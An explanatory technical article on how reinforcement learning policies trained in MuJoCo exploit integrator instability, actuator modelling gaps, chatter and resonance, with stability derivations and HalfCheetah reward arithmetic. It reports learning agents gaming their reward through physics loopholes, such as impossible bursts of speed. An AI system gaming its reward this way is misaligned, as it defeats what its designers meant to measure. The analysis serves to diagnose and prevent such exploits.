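# How learning agents exploit physics simulators with rapid motor commands: numerical instability and resonance in MuJoCo

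## How a simulated robot is trained, and where errors can enter

Robotics researchers often train a robot's controller in a physics simulator before using it on a real robot. The simulator computes how a jointed body moves when its motors push on it and when it touches the ground or an object. The usual training method, reinforcement learning, adjusts the controller by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward. Because the reward depends on the simulated motion, a controller can raise it through errors in the computation as well as through competent movement. Rapidly switching the motor commands can cause such errors, making a simulated body gain energy without a physical source, fly off at an impossible speed, or move in a way that no real motor could produce.

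MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a popular physics engine (the part of a simulator that computes the mechanics) in this field. Todorov writes in *MuJoCo*, his manual for versions up to 2.0, that development began in 2009 at a University of Washington laboratory that needed a better simulator for its optimal control research. According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, DeepMind acquired the engine in October 2021 and made it open source in May 2022.

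### What a physics engine computes

A MuJoCo model consists mainly of rigid bodies connected by joints. Two lists of numbers describe its mechanical state at any moment, the joint positions and the joint velocities. The engine's equation of motion, as it stands in MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, is

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

This is Newton's second law for a jointed body. Here $v$ is the list of joint velocities, $\dot{v}$ is the list of accelerations, and $M$ is the body's inertia, which changes with its pose. The term $\tau$ contains the applied forces, including those from the motors. The term $f$ contains the forces that enforce contacts and joint limits, such as the push of the ground on a foot, and $J^{T}$ converts them into forces on the joints. The term $c$ contains gravity and the forces that come from rotation. Given the current state and the motor forces, the engine calculates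 $f$ and then solves for the accelerations.

The equation holds at all times, but a program can evaluate it only at discrete times. MuJoCo computes the accelerations, uses them to update the velocities and positions over a short interval, and repeats the process from the new state. The interval is the physics timestep, $h$, and the update rule is the integrator. A shorter timestep usually gives a result closer to the true solution but requires more computation per second of simulated time.

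Contact is also approximated. Real surfaces deform when they meet, in ways that depend on the material, and every engine replaces this with a simpler law. MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter describes its contact model and that model's main rival as "different approximations to physical reality". MuJoCo uses a soft contact model, which lets bodies overlap slightly while a computed force pushes them apart. The person who built the robot model may also have left out details such as play in the gears, bending in the limbs, or the speed at which a motor runs out of torque.

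### One control step in HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah is a standard reinforcement learning task whose timing and reward are simple enough to follow by hand. It is part of Gymnasium, a task library that the Farama Foundation maintains. The robot has two legs, with a motor at the thigh, shin and foot of each, and can move only in a vertical plane. Its goal is to run forward as fast as possible, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page.

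At each step, the controller receives an observation, which for HalfCheetah is a list of 17 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the body and its joints. By default the list omits the robot's horizontal position, so the controller cannot directly read how far the robot has run. The controller, called the policy in reinforcement learning, is a learned function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to motor commands. For HalfCheetah it outputs six commands, each between −1 and 1.

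MuJoCo next turns each command into a force. In the simplest actuators, such as HalfCheetah's torque motors, the force is the command multiplied by a fixed gain. MuJoCo then scales this force by the model's gearing and applies it to the hinge. Nothing limits how fast the torque can change, so if the command jumps from −1 to 1, the torque jumps with it. A modeller can also add an internal state to an actuator so that its force lags behind the command. Another common actuator is the position servo, in which the command sets a target angle and the actuator pulls the joint toward it much as a spring would.

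The engine holds the motor commands fixed while it advances the state by five physics timesteps of 0.01 s each, recomputing the contact forces and accelerations every time. The number of physics timesteps per command is called the frame skip, and their total length, here 0.05 s, is the control step. The task then returns a reward and a new observation, and the policy issues its next six commands.

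The policy issues 20 sets of commands per second, so the fastest alternation it can produce, full forward then full reverse, repeats ten times per second. An episode lasts 1,000 control steps, or 5,000 physics timesteps, which is 50 seconds of simulated time. The Farama Foundation states that HalfCheetah never terminates, so every episode runs to its full length even if the robot falls over.

The physics timestep and the control step are separate because the physics often needs very small timesteps to stay stable, and the policy shouldn't have to choose an action at each one. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020), which describes DeepMind's package of MuJoCo tasks, gives this explanation and the example of a humanoid running down a corridor. Its physics timestep is 0.005 s and its control step is 0.03 s, a frame skip of 6. For new robots, Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium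 MuJoCo v5 Environments* guide recommends a control step between 0.01 and 0.1 s. Shorter steps allow more precise movement, but the policy needs more actions to reach a goal.

### The reward

HalfCheetah's reward for one control step, with the default settings, is

$$r_t = \frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{0.05} - 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{6} a_{i,t}^{2}$$

where $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ are the robot's horizontal positions before and after the step and $a_{i,t}$ is the command to motor $i$. The first term is the average forward velocity over the control step. The second is a charge for large commands.

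The penalty for motor commands is small compared with the reward for moving forward. Over an episode, the velocity terms add up to the distance between start and finish divided by 0.05, because the intermediate positions cancel. Each metre gained is therefore worth 20 points, whether the robot gallops steadily or covers the distance in a single violent lurch. A policy that held all six motors at full command throughout would lose 0.6 points per control step, or 600 over the episode, and 30 metres of progress would offset that. Because the formula squares each command, a motor that flips between −1 and 1 incurs the same penalty as one held at 1.

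The velocity term in Gymnasium's cheetah task also has no upper limit, so a computed speed of 100 m/s yields ten times as much reward from that term as 10 m/s. In DeepMind's version, the Cheetah task that Tassa and colleagues describe, the reward increases in proportion to forward speed up to 10 m/s and then stays constant.

### What training maximises

In reinforcement learning an agent interacts with an environment step by step and tries to learn a policy that maximises its future reward. The environment here is the simulated robot together with the reward formula. A typical algorithm works on the discounted sum

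$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i} r_i$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for a little more than late ones. Training starts from a policy whose commands are close to random. The algorithm runs the policy, records which commands preceded unusually high reward, changes the network so that those commands become more likely in similar states, and repeats.

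In its common form, the method uses only the observations, the commands and the rewards. It does not need the equation of motion, and nobody gives it a description of running. If a gallop emerges, it is because galloping moved $x$ forward with less effort than the alternatives the algorithm had tried.

Training involves a very large number of attempts. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained a robot hand to turn a cube by simulating 8,192 copies of the task in parallel, which took about 35 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. So many attempts make hard skills learnable, but they also give the algorithm many chances to encounter a flaw in the simulated physics that an engineer might never find by hand. If the flaw raises the reward, the algorithm will reinforce the commands that led to it.

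### From the simulator to a real robot

Some tasks, such as HalfCheetah, exist only as benchmarks. In robotics, the aim is sim-to-real transfer, which means training a policy in simulation and then running it on hardware. Zakka and colleagues divide the work into four steps: building a simulated environment that matches the real world, expressing the desired behaviour as a reward, training a policy, and deploying it on the robot. They give safety and the ease of collecting data as the reasons for using simulation. An untrained policy falls constantly, and in simulation those falls don't damage any hardware.

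The approach works well enough to have become a leading one. The same team deployed policies on six robot platforms in under eight weeks. Their walking policies for a four-legged robot and three humanoids transferred to the real robots without further training on hardware. On a Franka arm, a policy that pushed a block into a target position and orientation succeeded in 85.7% of 35 hardware trials. That policy set the torque of seven joints 200 times per second, ten times HalfCheetah's command rate, so frequent commands do not by themselves mean that something has gone wrong. The training included random delays in sensing and acting to mimic the latency of real hardware.

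Their robot hand did less well. Over ten trials, it completed between 1 and 27 cube rotations before failing, with a median of 3.5. Most often, the cube got wedged between the fingers and the palm. Sometimes the index finger and thumb locked together, which the team attributed to flex in the low-cost hardware; a finger modelled as a chain of rigid bodies does not flex. They suggested that more accurate collision shapes in the model and better camera coverage could help. Here the mismatch between model and machine only made the policy perform worse, but training can also produce a policy that succeeds only because of such a mismatch.

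### Errors that pay

The training algorithm receives the computed motion and a reward derived from it, but no information about how a real body would have moved. An error that moves the simulated robot forward raises the reward just as a better stride does, and the algorithm reinforces both in the same way. Such errors do not average out over many attempts, as random noise would, because training selects the commands whose errors raise the reward.

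Todorov, who created MuJoCo, treated this as a design constraint from early on. Explaining why his laboratory needed a new engine, he wrote that running a simulator inside an optimisation loop demands strict accuracy and stability "because optimizers automatically search for loopholes in the physics". The introduction to the current *Overview* no longer includes that sentence. Tassa and colleagues at DeepMind also warn that learning agents are very good at finding and exploiting instabilities. They trace the observation to Karl Sims, who wrote in 1994 that any bugs that let energy leak into a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". Before releasing their benchmark, Tassa's team ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the tasks until they judged the physics stable and non-exploitable. These are the judgements of people who build simulators, and no set of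 examples could prove that such bugs will inevitably be exploited. But there are recorded cases of exploitation, including HalfCheetah runs that broke the simulator.

Different parts of the loop introduce different errors. When the engine advances the simulation by a time step, it can compute motion that does not follow from the equations. Behaviour that depends on such motion is a numerical artefact, and it disappears when the engine solves the same equations more accurately. The worst form is numerical instability, in which the integrator makes the computed motion grow from step to step.

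The actuator model introduces another kind of error. HalfCheetah's motors deliver whatever torque the policy commands, instantly and at any joint speed, whereas a real motor takes time to respond and loses torque as it spins faster. A gait that relies on instant torque reversals can be a correct solution of the simulator's equations and still be impossible for a real robot. Shortening the timestep won't fix this, because the error is in how the motor is modelled.

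The reward formula can fail even where the physics is sound. It rewards displacement, so a HalfCheetah that flips onto its back and pushes itself along receives as much reward per metre as one that runs. A reward exploit is behaviour that receives high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The term also covers policies that benefit from a numerical artefact or a modelling gap, so the categories can overlap. For example, a runner that gains speed from an unstable integrator is exploiting a numerical artefact, and its behaviour is also a reward exploit because the formula rewards that speed.

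## How a time-stepped simulation gains energy and diverges

The simplest system in which a time-stepped simulation can create energy is a mass on a frictionless spring, which should oscillate forever at the same amplitude. The same error can occur in simulated robots because a joint under a position servo obeys the same equation, with the servo in place of the spring.

### A mass on a spring

The equation is $\ddot q = -\omega^2 q$, where $q$ is the displacement and $\omega$ is the natural frequency in radians per second. The energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 q^2$, which stays constant in the true motion.

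The most obvious integrator is explicit Euler. It takes the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step and assumes that both stay constant until the end:

$$v_{t+h} = v_t - h\omega^2 q_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h v_t$$

Squaring and adding these, with the cross terms cancelling, gives

$$v_{t+h}^2 + \omega^2 q_{t+h}^2 = \left(1 + (\omega h)^2\right)\left(v_t^2 + \omega^2 q_t^2\right)$$

With explicit Euler, the energy and the squared amplitude grow at every step, however small the timestep. On a graph of $v$ against $\omega q$, the true motion follows a circle. Explicit Euler moves along the tangent, so each step ends outside the circle it started on. With $\omega h = 0.1$, or about 63 steps per oscillation, the energy rises by 1% per step and almost doubles in each cycle.

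MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler. Its default is semi-implicit Euler, which MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter calls "strictly better". It updates the velocity first and then moves the position using the new velocity. Eliminating the velocity from the two updates leaves a rule that links three successive positions:

$$q_{n+1} = \left(2 - (\omega h)^2\right) q_n - q_{n-1}$$

Trying a solution of the form $q_n = \lambda^n$ gives $\lambda^2 - (2 - (\omega h)^2)\lambda + 1 = 0$. The two roots multiply to 1. While $\omega h$ is below 2 they are complex numbers of magnitude 1, so the computed motion oscillates without growing. Above 2 they are real and negative, and one of them has magnitude

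$$|\lambda| = \frac{(\omega h)^2 - 2 + \omega h\sqrt{(\omega h)^2 - 4}}{2} > 1$$

The displacement then changes sign and grows by this factor at every step. One cycle of the true oscillation lasts $2\pi/\omega$, so the condition $\omega h < 2$ requires more than 3.14 timesteps per cycle.

Semi-implicit Euler can be inaccurate even when it is stable. It conserves $v^2 + \omega^2 q^2 - \omega^2 h\,qv$ rather than the energy, so the motion follows an ellipse instead of a circle. The energy rises and falls along the ellipse, and its highest value can be up to $(2+\omega h)/(2-\omega h)$ times its lowest. This factor is 3 when $\omega h = 1$. As $\omega h$ approaches 2, the ellipse stretches without limit and the factor goes to infinity.

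### A servo that diverges in nine steps

A limb with an inertia of 0.01 kg·m², driven by a position servo with a stiffness of 1,000 N·m per radian, has a natural frequency of $\sqrt{1000/0.01}$, or about 316 rad/s (50 oscillations per second). The timestep therefore has to stay below $2/316$ s, or about 6.3 ms.

At a timestep of 10 ms, $(\omega h)^2$ is 10 and the growth factor is about 7.9. If the joint starts at rest, 0.001 rad from its target, a real undamped servo would keep it within 0.001 rad of the target. In the simulation, the displacement after each of the first four steps is −0.009, 0.071, −0.559 and 4.4 rad, so by the fourth step the limb has turned more than half a revolution past its target. After nine steps, or 0.09 s of simulated time, the servo's commanded acceleration is about $1.3\times10^{10}$ rad/s².

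With a 5 ms timestep the same servo is stable, but the simulated joint oscillates about 15% too fast.

The growth factor depends only on stiffness, inertia and timestep, not on the motor command. But a policy can still affect it by changing the body's pose, which changes its inertia. If the limb has an inertia of 0.04 kg·m² when stretched out and 0.01 kg·m² when folded, the limit on the timestep is 12.6 ms stretched out and 6.3 ms folded. At a timestep of 10 ms, the servo is stable until the policy folds the limb. A sudden change of target then makes the initial error larger, so the simulation diverges sooner.

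In a robot with many joints, the part that oscillates fastest limits the timestep. MuJoCo's documentation gives the longest stable timestep as roughly $2/\omega_{\max}$, where $\omega_{\max}$ is that part's natural frequency. A single light, stiffly controlled finger can therefore limit the timestep for a whole humanoid.

The same limit applies to DART, another physics engine for robotics that uses semi-implicit Euler by default. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* warns that many control gains that are stable at a timestep of 1/1000 s are unstable at 1/60 s. In the formula, the highest stable stiffness is inversely proportional to the square of the timestep, so moving from 1/1000 s to 1/60 s reduces it by a factor of about 280.

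### Damping can lower the limit

Joint friction can help keep a simulation stable, depending on which velocity the integrator uses to compute the friction force.

At the edge of stability, the joint jumps between $+Q$ and $-Q$ on alternate steps. Its velocity alternates between $+2Q/h$ and $-2Q/h$, a change of $4Q/h$ per step. The undamped spring changes the velocity by $h\omega^2 Q$ per step, and setting the two changes equal gives $\omega h = 2$, as before.

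Now add damping with damping ratio $\zeta$, which produces a deceleration of $2\zeta\omega v$. If the integrator uses the old velocity (explicit damping), the joint at $+Q$ has just arrived with a velocity of $+2Q/h$, so the damping force pushes it back toward zero. The spring pushes in that direction too, and the two together overshoot more than the spring would alone. If the integrator uses the new velocity (implicit damping), the damping force opposes the jump. The conditions for the edge of stability become

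$$(\omega h)^2 + 4\zeta\,\omega h = 4 \quad\text{(explicit)}, \qquad (\omega h)^2 - 4\zeta\,\omega h = 4 \quad\text{(implicit)}$$

and their solutions are

$$\omega h < 2\left(\sqrt{1+\zeta^2} - \zeta\right) \quad\text{(explicit)}, \qquad \omega h < 2\left(\sqrt{1+\zeta^2} + \zeta\right) \quad\text{(implicit)}$$

For the servo above, the longest stable timesteps are:

| Damping ratio | Explicit: limit on ωh | Explicit: longest timestep | Implicit: limit on ωh | Implicit: longest timestep |
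|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 6.3 ms | 2.00 | 6.3 ms |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 5.7 ms | 2.21 | 7.0 ms |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 3.9 ms | 3.24 | 10.2 ms |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.6 ms | 4.83 | 15.3 ms |

An engineer who sees a joint shaking and adds damping can therefore make the simulation worse, if the integrator computes that damping explicitly.

The same kind of overshoot can occur inside an actuator. MuJoCo has an optional actuator filter that makes the force lag behind the command with a time constant $T$. Under Euler integration, each step multiplies the gap between the filter's output and a constant command by $1 - h/T$. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the filter diverges when $T < h$, but by this formula it diverges only when $T < h/2$. When $T$ is between $h/2$ and $h$, the output alternates above and below the command but still settles. Another filter type uses the exact solution and is stable for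 any positive $T$.

A modeller can also specify damping that adds energy. MuJoCo allows a damping force of $-(av + bv|v| + cv^3)$, where $v$ is the joint's velocity. If $a$ and $c$ are positive but $b$ is negative with $b^2 > 4ac$, the force pushes the joint in its direction of motion over a range of speeds. The model compiler does not check for this, and a shorter timestep won't remove it, because the model's equations themselves produce the energy gain.

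### A torque limit turns the explosion into chatter

The servo in the example would command an enormous torque within a few steps. Many models cap the torque an actuator can deliver, which prevents exponential growth but does not restore the correct motion.

Give the servo a limit of 10 N·m and the joint a damping of 0.5 N·m per rad/s, computed implicitly, as MuJoCo's default integrator computes joint damping. That corresponds to a damping ratio of about 0.08, too little to make a 10 ms timestep stable. Starting again from an error of 0.001 rad, the joint exceeds the cap within two steps. It then settles into a steady pattern in which it jumps 0.04 rad (about 2.3 degrees) one way and 0.04 rad back on alternate steps, at 4 rad/s, with the torque at full positive and full negative in turn. These figures follow from the balance used above. The capped torque produces an acceleration $A$ of 1,000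 rad/s², the damping removes $\beta = 50$ rad/s² for each rad/s of speed, and the distance between the two ends is

$$2Q = \frac{h^2 A}{2 + \beta h} = 0.04 \text{ rad}$$

In the exact solution of the same equations, with the same cap, the joint would come to rest at the target. The chatter's frequency also shows that time-stepping causes it, because a full cycle takes two timesteps. The joint shakes 50 times per second with a 10 ms timestep and 62.5 times per second with an 8 ms timestep, and it stops shaking at 5 ms.

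Without damping, the cap only slows the growth. Each step can change the joint's speed by at most 10 rad/s, but the changes can accumulate. From the same starting error, the undamped joint reaches 37 rad/s by the 29th step.

Chatter is more useful to a policy than an explosion, since the simulation continues with plausible values and the policy keeps collecting reward. The policy can hold the servo's target still while the torque reverses at every physics timestep, so a penalty on large or rapidly changing commands would not apply to the shaking. The policy can move the target to choose where the limb shakes, and if the limb touches the ground, the contact forces may convert some of the shaking into travel.

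The shaking can also be hard to see in the data. With an even frame skip, the policy receives an observation every 2, 4 or 6 timesteps, when the joint is always at the same end of its swing. The recorded angle therefore stays constant, even though the recorded velocity stays at 4 rad/s.

### Energy from fast rotation

An integrator can also introduce errors through forces that depend on products of velocities, which MuJoCo includes in the term $c$ of its equation of motion. These are Coriolis and centripetal forces in a chain of linked bodies, and gyroscopic forces in a single spinning body. The error they produce is separate from the errors involving springs and dampers, and can occur in a model that has no springs.

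The free spinning body is the easiest case. Let $\Omega_1, \Omega_2, \Omega_3$ be its rates of spin about its three principal axes and $I_1, I_2, I_3$ its moments of inertia about them. Its motion obeys

$$I_1\dot\Omega_1 = (I_2 - I_3)\,\Omega_2\Omega_3$$

and two matching equations for the other axes. Call the three right-hand sides $g_1, g_2, g_3$. In the true motion these torques do no work, because $\Omega_1 g_1 + \Omega_2 g_2 + \Omega_3 g_3$ is always zero. They change the direction of the spin and leave its energy alone.

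An integrator that computes the torques at the start of a step and applies them for the whole step changes each $\Omega_i$ by $h g_i / I_i$. The kinetic energy then changes by

$$\Delta E = \frac{h^2}{2}\left(\frac{g_1^2}{I_1} + \frac{g_2^2}{I_2} + \frac{g_3^2}{I_3}\right)$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only when all three torques are zero, as in a steady spin about one principal axis. A tumbling body therefore gains energy at every step. Semi-implicit Euler has the same problem because it uses the new velocity only in the position update, while this error arises entirely in the velocity update.

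Unlike the oscillator's, this gain also depends on speed. Each torque grows with the square of the spin, so the fraction of energy gained per step grows with $(h\Omega)^2$. A body with moments of inertia of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 kg·m², spinning at 10 rad/s about all three axes, gains about 0.23% of its energy in the next 10 ms step. At 100 rad/s, it gains about 23%. The extra energy makes the body spin faster, which increases the next gain, so no fixed timestep is safe for every motion.

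In a linked chain, such as an upper arm and a forearm, similar forces pass energy between the bodies as the pose changes. When the integrator computes these forces from the state at the start of the step, the transfers no longer balance and the chain can gain energy. This error is largest at high speeds, so a policy increases it by whipping a limb around or sending the whole robot tumbling.

Two nearly identical starting states of a pendulum chain can lead to very different motions within a short time, even with a perfect integrator. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter, many physical systems amplify tiny numerical differences exponentially. Two runs that drift apart are therefore not proof of an integration error. An unexplained rise in total energy is better evidence of one.

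### MuJoCo's five integrators

MuJoCo offers five integrators, which differ mainly in the forces they treat implicitly, that is, evaluate at the end of the step instead of the start. The end state is not known in advance, so the engine estimates how the forces will change during the step from their derivatives. For forces that depend on velocity, the update is

$$(M + hD)(v_{t+h} - v_t) = h M a_t$$

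where $a_t$ is the acceleration at the start of the step and $D$ measures how strongly the forces oppose an increase in velocity. The effect is to add $hD$ to the body's inertia, so that strongly damped joints respond more gently. Leaving a force out of $D$ means treating it explicitly.

| Integrator | Damping | Springs and servo stiffness | Coriolis and gyroscopic forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Implicit for joint damping only | Explicit | Explicit |
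| implicit | Implicit for joints, actuators, fluid drag and most tendons | Explicit | Implicit |
| implicitfast | As in implicit | Explicit | Explicit, except for standalone free bodies |
| RK4 | Explicit, with four evaluations per step | Explicit, with four evaluations per step | Explicit, with four evaluations per step |
| discrete | Implicit for joints, tendons, actuators, deformable parts and fluid drag | Implicit | As in implicitfast |

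**Euler** is semi-implicit Euler with implicit joint damping. Damping added through an actuator, such as a servo's velocity gain, is still explicit and so lowers the stability limit. MuJoCo's developers now suggest Euler only for compatibility with older models. In their example of an ellipsoid rolling down a slope, Euler quickly diverges.

**The implicit integrator** treats nearly all velocity-dependent forces implicitly, including Coriolis forces. It excludes contact and other constraint forces because including them brought little benefit in the developers' tests. It also excludes the damping of tendons that connect different branches of the robot's body. It treats servo stiffness explicitly, so the 6.3 ms limit in the undamped servo example still applies.

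The implicitfast integrator, which the developers recommend for most models, drops the Coriolis terms from $D$ to save computation. MuJoCo's documentation justifies this by noting that these forces change rapidly only in fast-rotating pendulums and spinning bodies, "scenarios which are not common". This is reasonable for ordinary use but less reassuring in reinforcement learning, where training can make an uncommon motion common if it earns more reward.

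Implicitfast restores the gyroscopic terms for a free body with nothing jointed to it. When no force acts on such a body, it never gains kinetic energy, and it loses a little when it tumbles, at a rate that grows with $(h\Omega)^2$. A cube thrown by a robot hand gets this correction, but a legged robot's torso doesn't, because the legs attach to it through joints.

**RK4**, the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, evaluates the forces four times in each step and combines the results. For the undamped oscillator, it multiplies the energy by $1 - (\omega h)^6/72 + (\omega h)^8/576$ per step. The oscillator loses a little energy while $\omega h$ is below $2\sqrt2$, about 2.83, and gains energy above that. The servo in the example would be stable with steps of up to 8.9 ms, but at 10 ms the amplitude of its oscillation would still grow by a factor of about 2.1 per step.

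RK4 works best on systems that should conserve energy. In the developers' tests on such systems, it was more stable and more accurate than the single-step methods, even when those used a timestep four times shorter to match RK4's amount of computation. A complicated pendulum mechanism diverged quickly under Euler and implicitfast, while RK4 conserved its energy well. The implicit integrator also prevented divergence, but the pendulum lost energy. When velocity-dependent forces are large, an integrator that treats them implicitly can be much more stable than RK4. If a program splits each step in two to run the controller in between, MuJoCo uses Euler even if the user has selected RK4.

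### How the discrete integrator works

MuJoCo's developers added the **discrete** integrator in September 2026. It is the only one of the five that treats position-dependent forces implicitly. Its update is

$$(M + hD + h^2 K)\,a = f(q_t, v_t) - hKv_t + J^T f_c, \qquad v_{t+h} = v_t + ha, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + hv_{t+h}$$

Here $K$ is the stiffness of the springs and servos, $f$ contains the smooth forces such as gravity, springs and motors, and $f_c$ contains the contact and other constraint forces. The term $-hKv_t$ accounts for the stretch in the springs if the body keeps its present velocity, and $h^2K$ accounts for the stretch from the change in velocity.

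For the mass on a spring, this reduces to $v_{t+h} = v_t - h\omega^2 q_{t+h}$, in which the spring force comes from the position at the end of the step. Without damping, each step divides the energy by $1 + (\omega h)^2$, the same factor by which explicit Euler multiplies it. The servo doesn't diverge at any timestep, and at 10 ms its error shrinks by a factor of 3.3 per step instead of growing by a factor of 7.9.

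The other integrators first compute the constraint forces using the ordinary inertia $M$, then advance the state. The discrete integrator does both at once, so the contact forces and the velocity update use the same enlarged inertia. It also evaluates the contact springs at the end of the step. As a result, the acceleration it reports, unlike theirs, is the change in velocity divided by the timestep $h$, and it depends on $h$.

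This stability prevents the simulation from gaining energy from the spring, but it comes with an error in the opposite direction. A simulated spring with no friction loses energy as if it had a damping ratio of roughly $\omega h/2$. At $\omega h = 0.1$ that is 0.05, and the oscillation loses almost half its energy in each cycle. A robot with springy parts can therefore seem less springy in simulation than it is.

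This protection is incomplete. The enlarged inertia has to stay positive so that the engine can solve the equations reliably, which means it can only include forces that stabilise the motion. This excludes Coriolis forces, and the developers recommend the implicit integrator for mechanisms in which they dominate. The protection also depends on the constraint solver, the routine that calculates the contact forces. With the projected Gauss-Seidel solver, MuJoCo leaves actuator and tendon terms out of the enlarged inertia, so a stiff position servo is again integrated explicitly. Elastic cables can still alternate between higher and lower tension from one step to the next if the timestep is coarse and their damping is heavy. The developers describe the integrator as under active development.

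No integrator can treat the policy implicitly. A policy that pushes a joint back in proportion to its displacement acts like a spring, but it updates the force only once per control step, $H$. Even if the physics is solved exactly, holding the force constant between updates makes the squared amplitude of an otherwise undamped joint grow by a factor of $1 + (\omega H)^2/2$ per control step, as long as $\omega H$ is below 4. Shortening the physics timestep while keeping the control step fixed will therefore not remove the instability. A real robot with a digital controller running at the same rate would shake too.

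### What happens when the numbers become too large

At every step, MuJoCo checks the positions and velocities for extreme values, computes the accelerations, checks those, and then advances the state, as the code listing in the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation shows. A check fails if a number is undefined or its absolute value exceeds $10^{10}$, a constant listed in MuJoCo's *Globals* page. The Rust bindings in Docs.rs' *mujoco c.rs*, generated for an earlier version of MuJoCo, contain the same value.

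When a check fails, MuJoCo issues a warning and resets the simulation. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a help page for users of robot simulators, quotes a typical warning: "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC at DOF 1. The simulation is unstable." QACC is MuJoCo's list of joint accelerations, and DOF 1 identifies the direction of motion that failed. The page lists large joint forces, a large timestep and severe collisions between a robot's own parts among the common causes. For debugging, it suggests a timestep as short as 0.00001 s, which should remove the problem if the timestep is the cause.

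The acceleration threshold is so high that only the last stage of a divergence exceeds it. In the servo example, the joint is moving at about 1.9 million rad/s after eight steps, but its acceleration doesn't trigger the warning until the next step. Chatter never comes near the threshold. Neither would a fault that threw HalfCheetah 1,000 m forward in one control step and then died away, although the reward formula would give about 20,000 points for that movement.

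The reset returns the joints to the model's reference pose and sets the velocities, motor commands and simulated time to zero. If it occurs partway through a control step, the remaining timesteps in that step run with zero commands. Each reset also clears MuJoCo's earlier warning counts, so a long training run needs a separate record of how often the physics failed.

The training episode continues after a reset inside the engine unless the task's code checks for the warning. The policy receives its next observation from a robot that has jumped back to its starting pose. The effect on the reward depends on the formula. HalfCheetah's reward uses the change in horizontal position, so a robot that had travelled 30 m loses the 600 points it earned for that distance when it jumps back to zero. In a task that rewards measured speed, the robot would keep the reward from its impossible burst of speed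 and start again from a standing pose.

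## Resonance and soft contact under rapid commands

A servo that is too stiff for its timestep diverges regardless of what the policy commands. Resonance, by contrast, depends on the timing of the commands, because modest pushes repeated at a body's natural frequency build up a large motion. Real mechanisms also resonate, so a large response to rapid switching does not by itself show that the simulation is inaccurate. But time-stepping shifts a simulated joint's resonant frequency, and MuJoCo's contacts also act as springs, with settings that determine how much bodies bounce.

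### Which frequencies a policy can command

A policy that reverses a motor command at every control step of length $H$ produces a square wave that repeats every $2H$. For HalfCheetah, this gives a frequency of 10 Hz (ten cycles per second). Reversing the command at every second control step gives 5 Hz. Commands can take any value between −1 and 1, so a policy can also approximate a smooth oscillation at any frequency below 10 Hz.

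The ceiling depends on the task. It is 16.7 Hz for DeepMind's humanoid and 100 Hz for the policy that pushed a block with a Franka arm.

A square wave also contains faster oscillations. An ideal one of height 1 and frequency $f$ is the sum

$$u(t)=\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin 2\pi f t+\frac{1}{3}\sin 6\pi f t+\frac{1}{5}\sin 10\pi f t+\cdots\right)$$

Reversing a motor at 10 Hz also pushes the joint at 30 Hz with a third of the strength and at 50 Hz with a fifth. The sudden jumps in the command produce these odd harmonics, so a policy that cannot alternate faster than 10 Hz can still excite a part of the robot that vibrates at 30 Hz. An actuator whose force lags behind the command rounds off the jumps, which weakens the harmonics more than the 10 Hz component.

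In the simulation, the series stops at 50 Hz. The engine reads the control once per physics timestep, according to MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter, so HalfCheetah's torque is a sequence of values 10 ms apart. The fastest oscillation such a sequence can contain takes two timesteps, or 20 ms, per cycle. Harmonics above 50 Hz fold back onto the lower ones. For full reversals, the amplitudes become 1.29 at 10 Hz, 0.49 at 30 Hz and 0.20 at 50 Hz, compared with 1.27, 0.42 and 0.25 in the ideal wave.

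### What resonance does to a joint

A joint with a spring and a damper, driven by a motor, obeys

$$\ddot q + 2\zeta\omega\dot q + \omega^2 q = \omega^2 u(t)$$

Here $u$ is the deflection that the push would cause if it stayed constant. For a motor working against a spring, $u$ is the torque divided by the stiffness. For a position servo, it is the target angle. If $u$ oscillates smoothly at a frequency $\rho$ times the natural frequency, the joint settles into an oscillation whose amplitude is that of $u$ multiplied by the gain

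$$G = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)^2 + (2\zeta\rho)^2}}$$

At the natural frequency, $\rho = 1$ and the gain is $1/(2\zeta)$. A joint with a damping ratio of 0.05 swings ten times as far as it would under a constant push of the same strength. The push reverses when the velocity does, so the motor adds energy throughout the cycle. The swing grows until the damper removes as much energy per cycle as the motor supplies. It reaches 63% of its final size after $1/(2\pi\zeta)$ cycles. For this joint, that is about three cycles, or 0.3 s at 10 Hz.

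A joint without a spring has no resonance, and switching the motor's direction faster moves it less. If the motor's acceleration alternates between $+A$ and $-A$ every $H$ seconds, the joint swings through a total angle of $AH^2/4$. With $A$ at 1,000 rad/s², that is 0.63 rad when $H$ is 50 ms and 0.16 rad when $H$ is 25 ms. Faster switching can therefore produce a larger motion only where something pushes back like a spring, such as a servo, an elastic joint, a tendon or the ground.

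### How the timestep shifts the resonance

The previous section's rule for semi-implicit Euler has the solutions $e^{\pm i\theta}$ while the simulation is stable, where $\theta$ is the angle by which the oscillation advances in one timestep. The two solutions add up to $2\cos\theta$, and by the rule they also add up to $2-(\omega h)^2$. Equating the two gives

$$\sin\frac{\theta}{2} = \frac{\omega h}{2}$$

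The true oscillation advances by $\omega h$ per step, and $\theta$ is always larger, so the simulated joint oscillates too fast. The error is about 1% at $\omega h = 0.5$, 5% at $\omega h = 1$ and 13% at $\omega h = 1.5$. At the stability limit, $\omega h = 2$, it reaches 57%.

The resonance moves with it. If the integrator treats the joint's damping implicitly, as MuJoCo's Euler integrator does, the gain at the shifted frequency is still exactly $1/(2\zeta)$. The simulation therefore resonates strongly at a frequency where the robot model should not, and a harmonic of the policy's commands can fall on that frequency.

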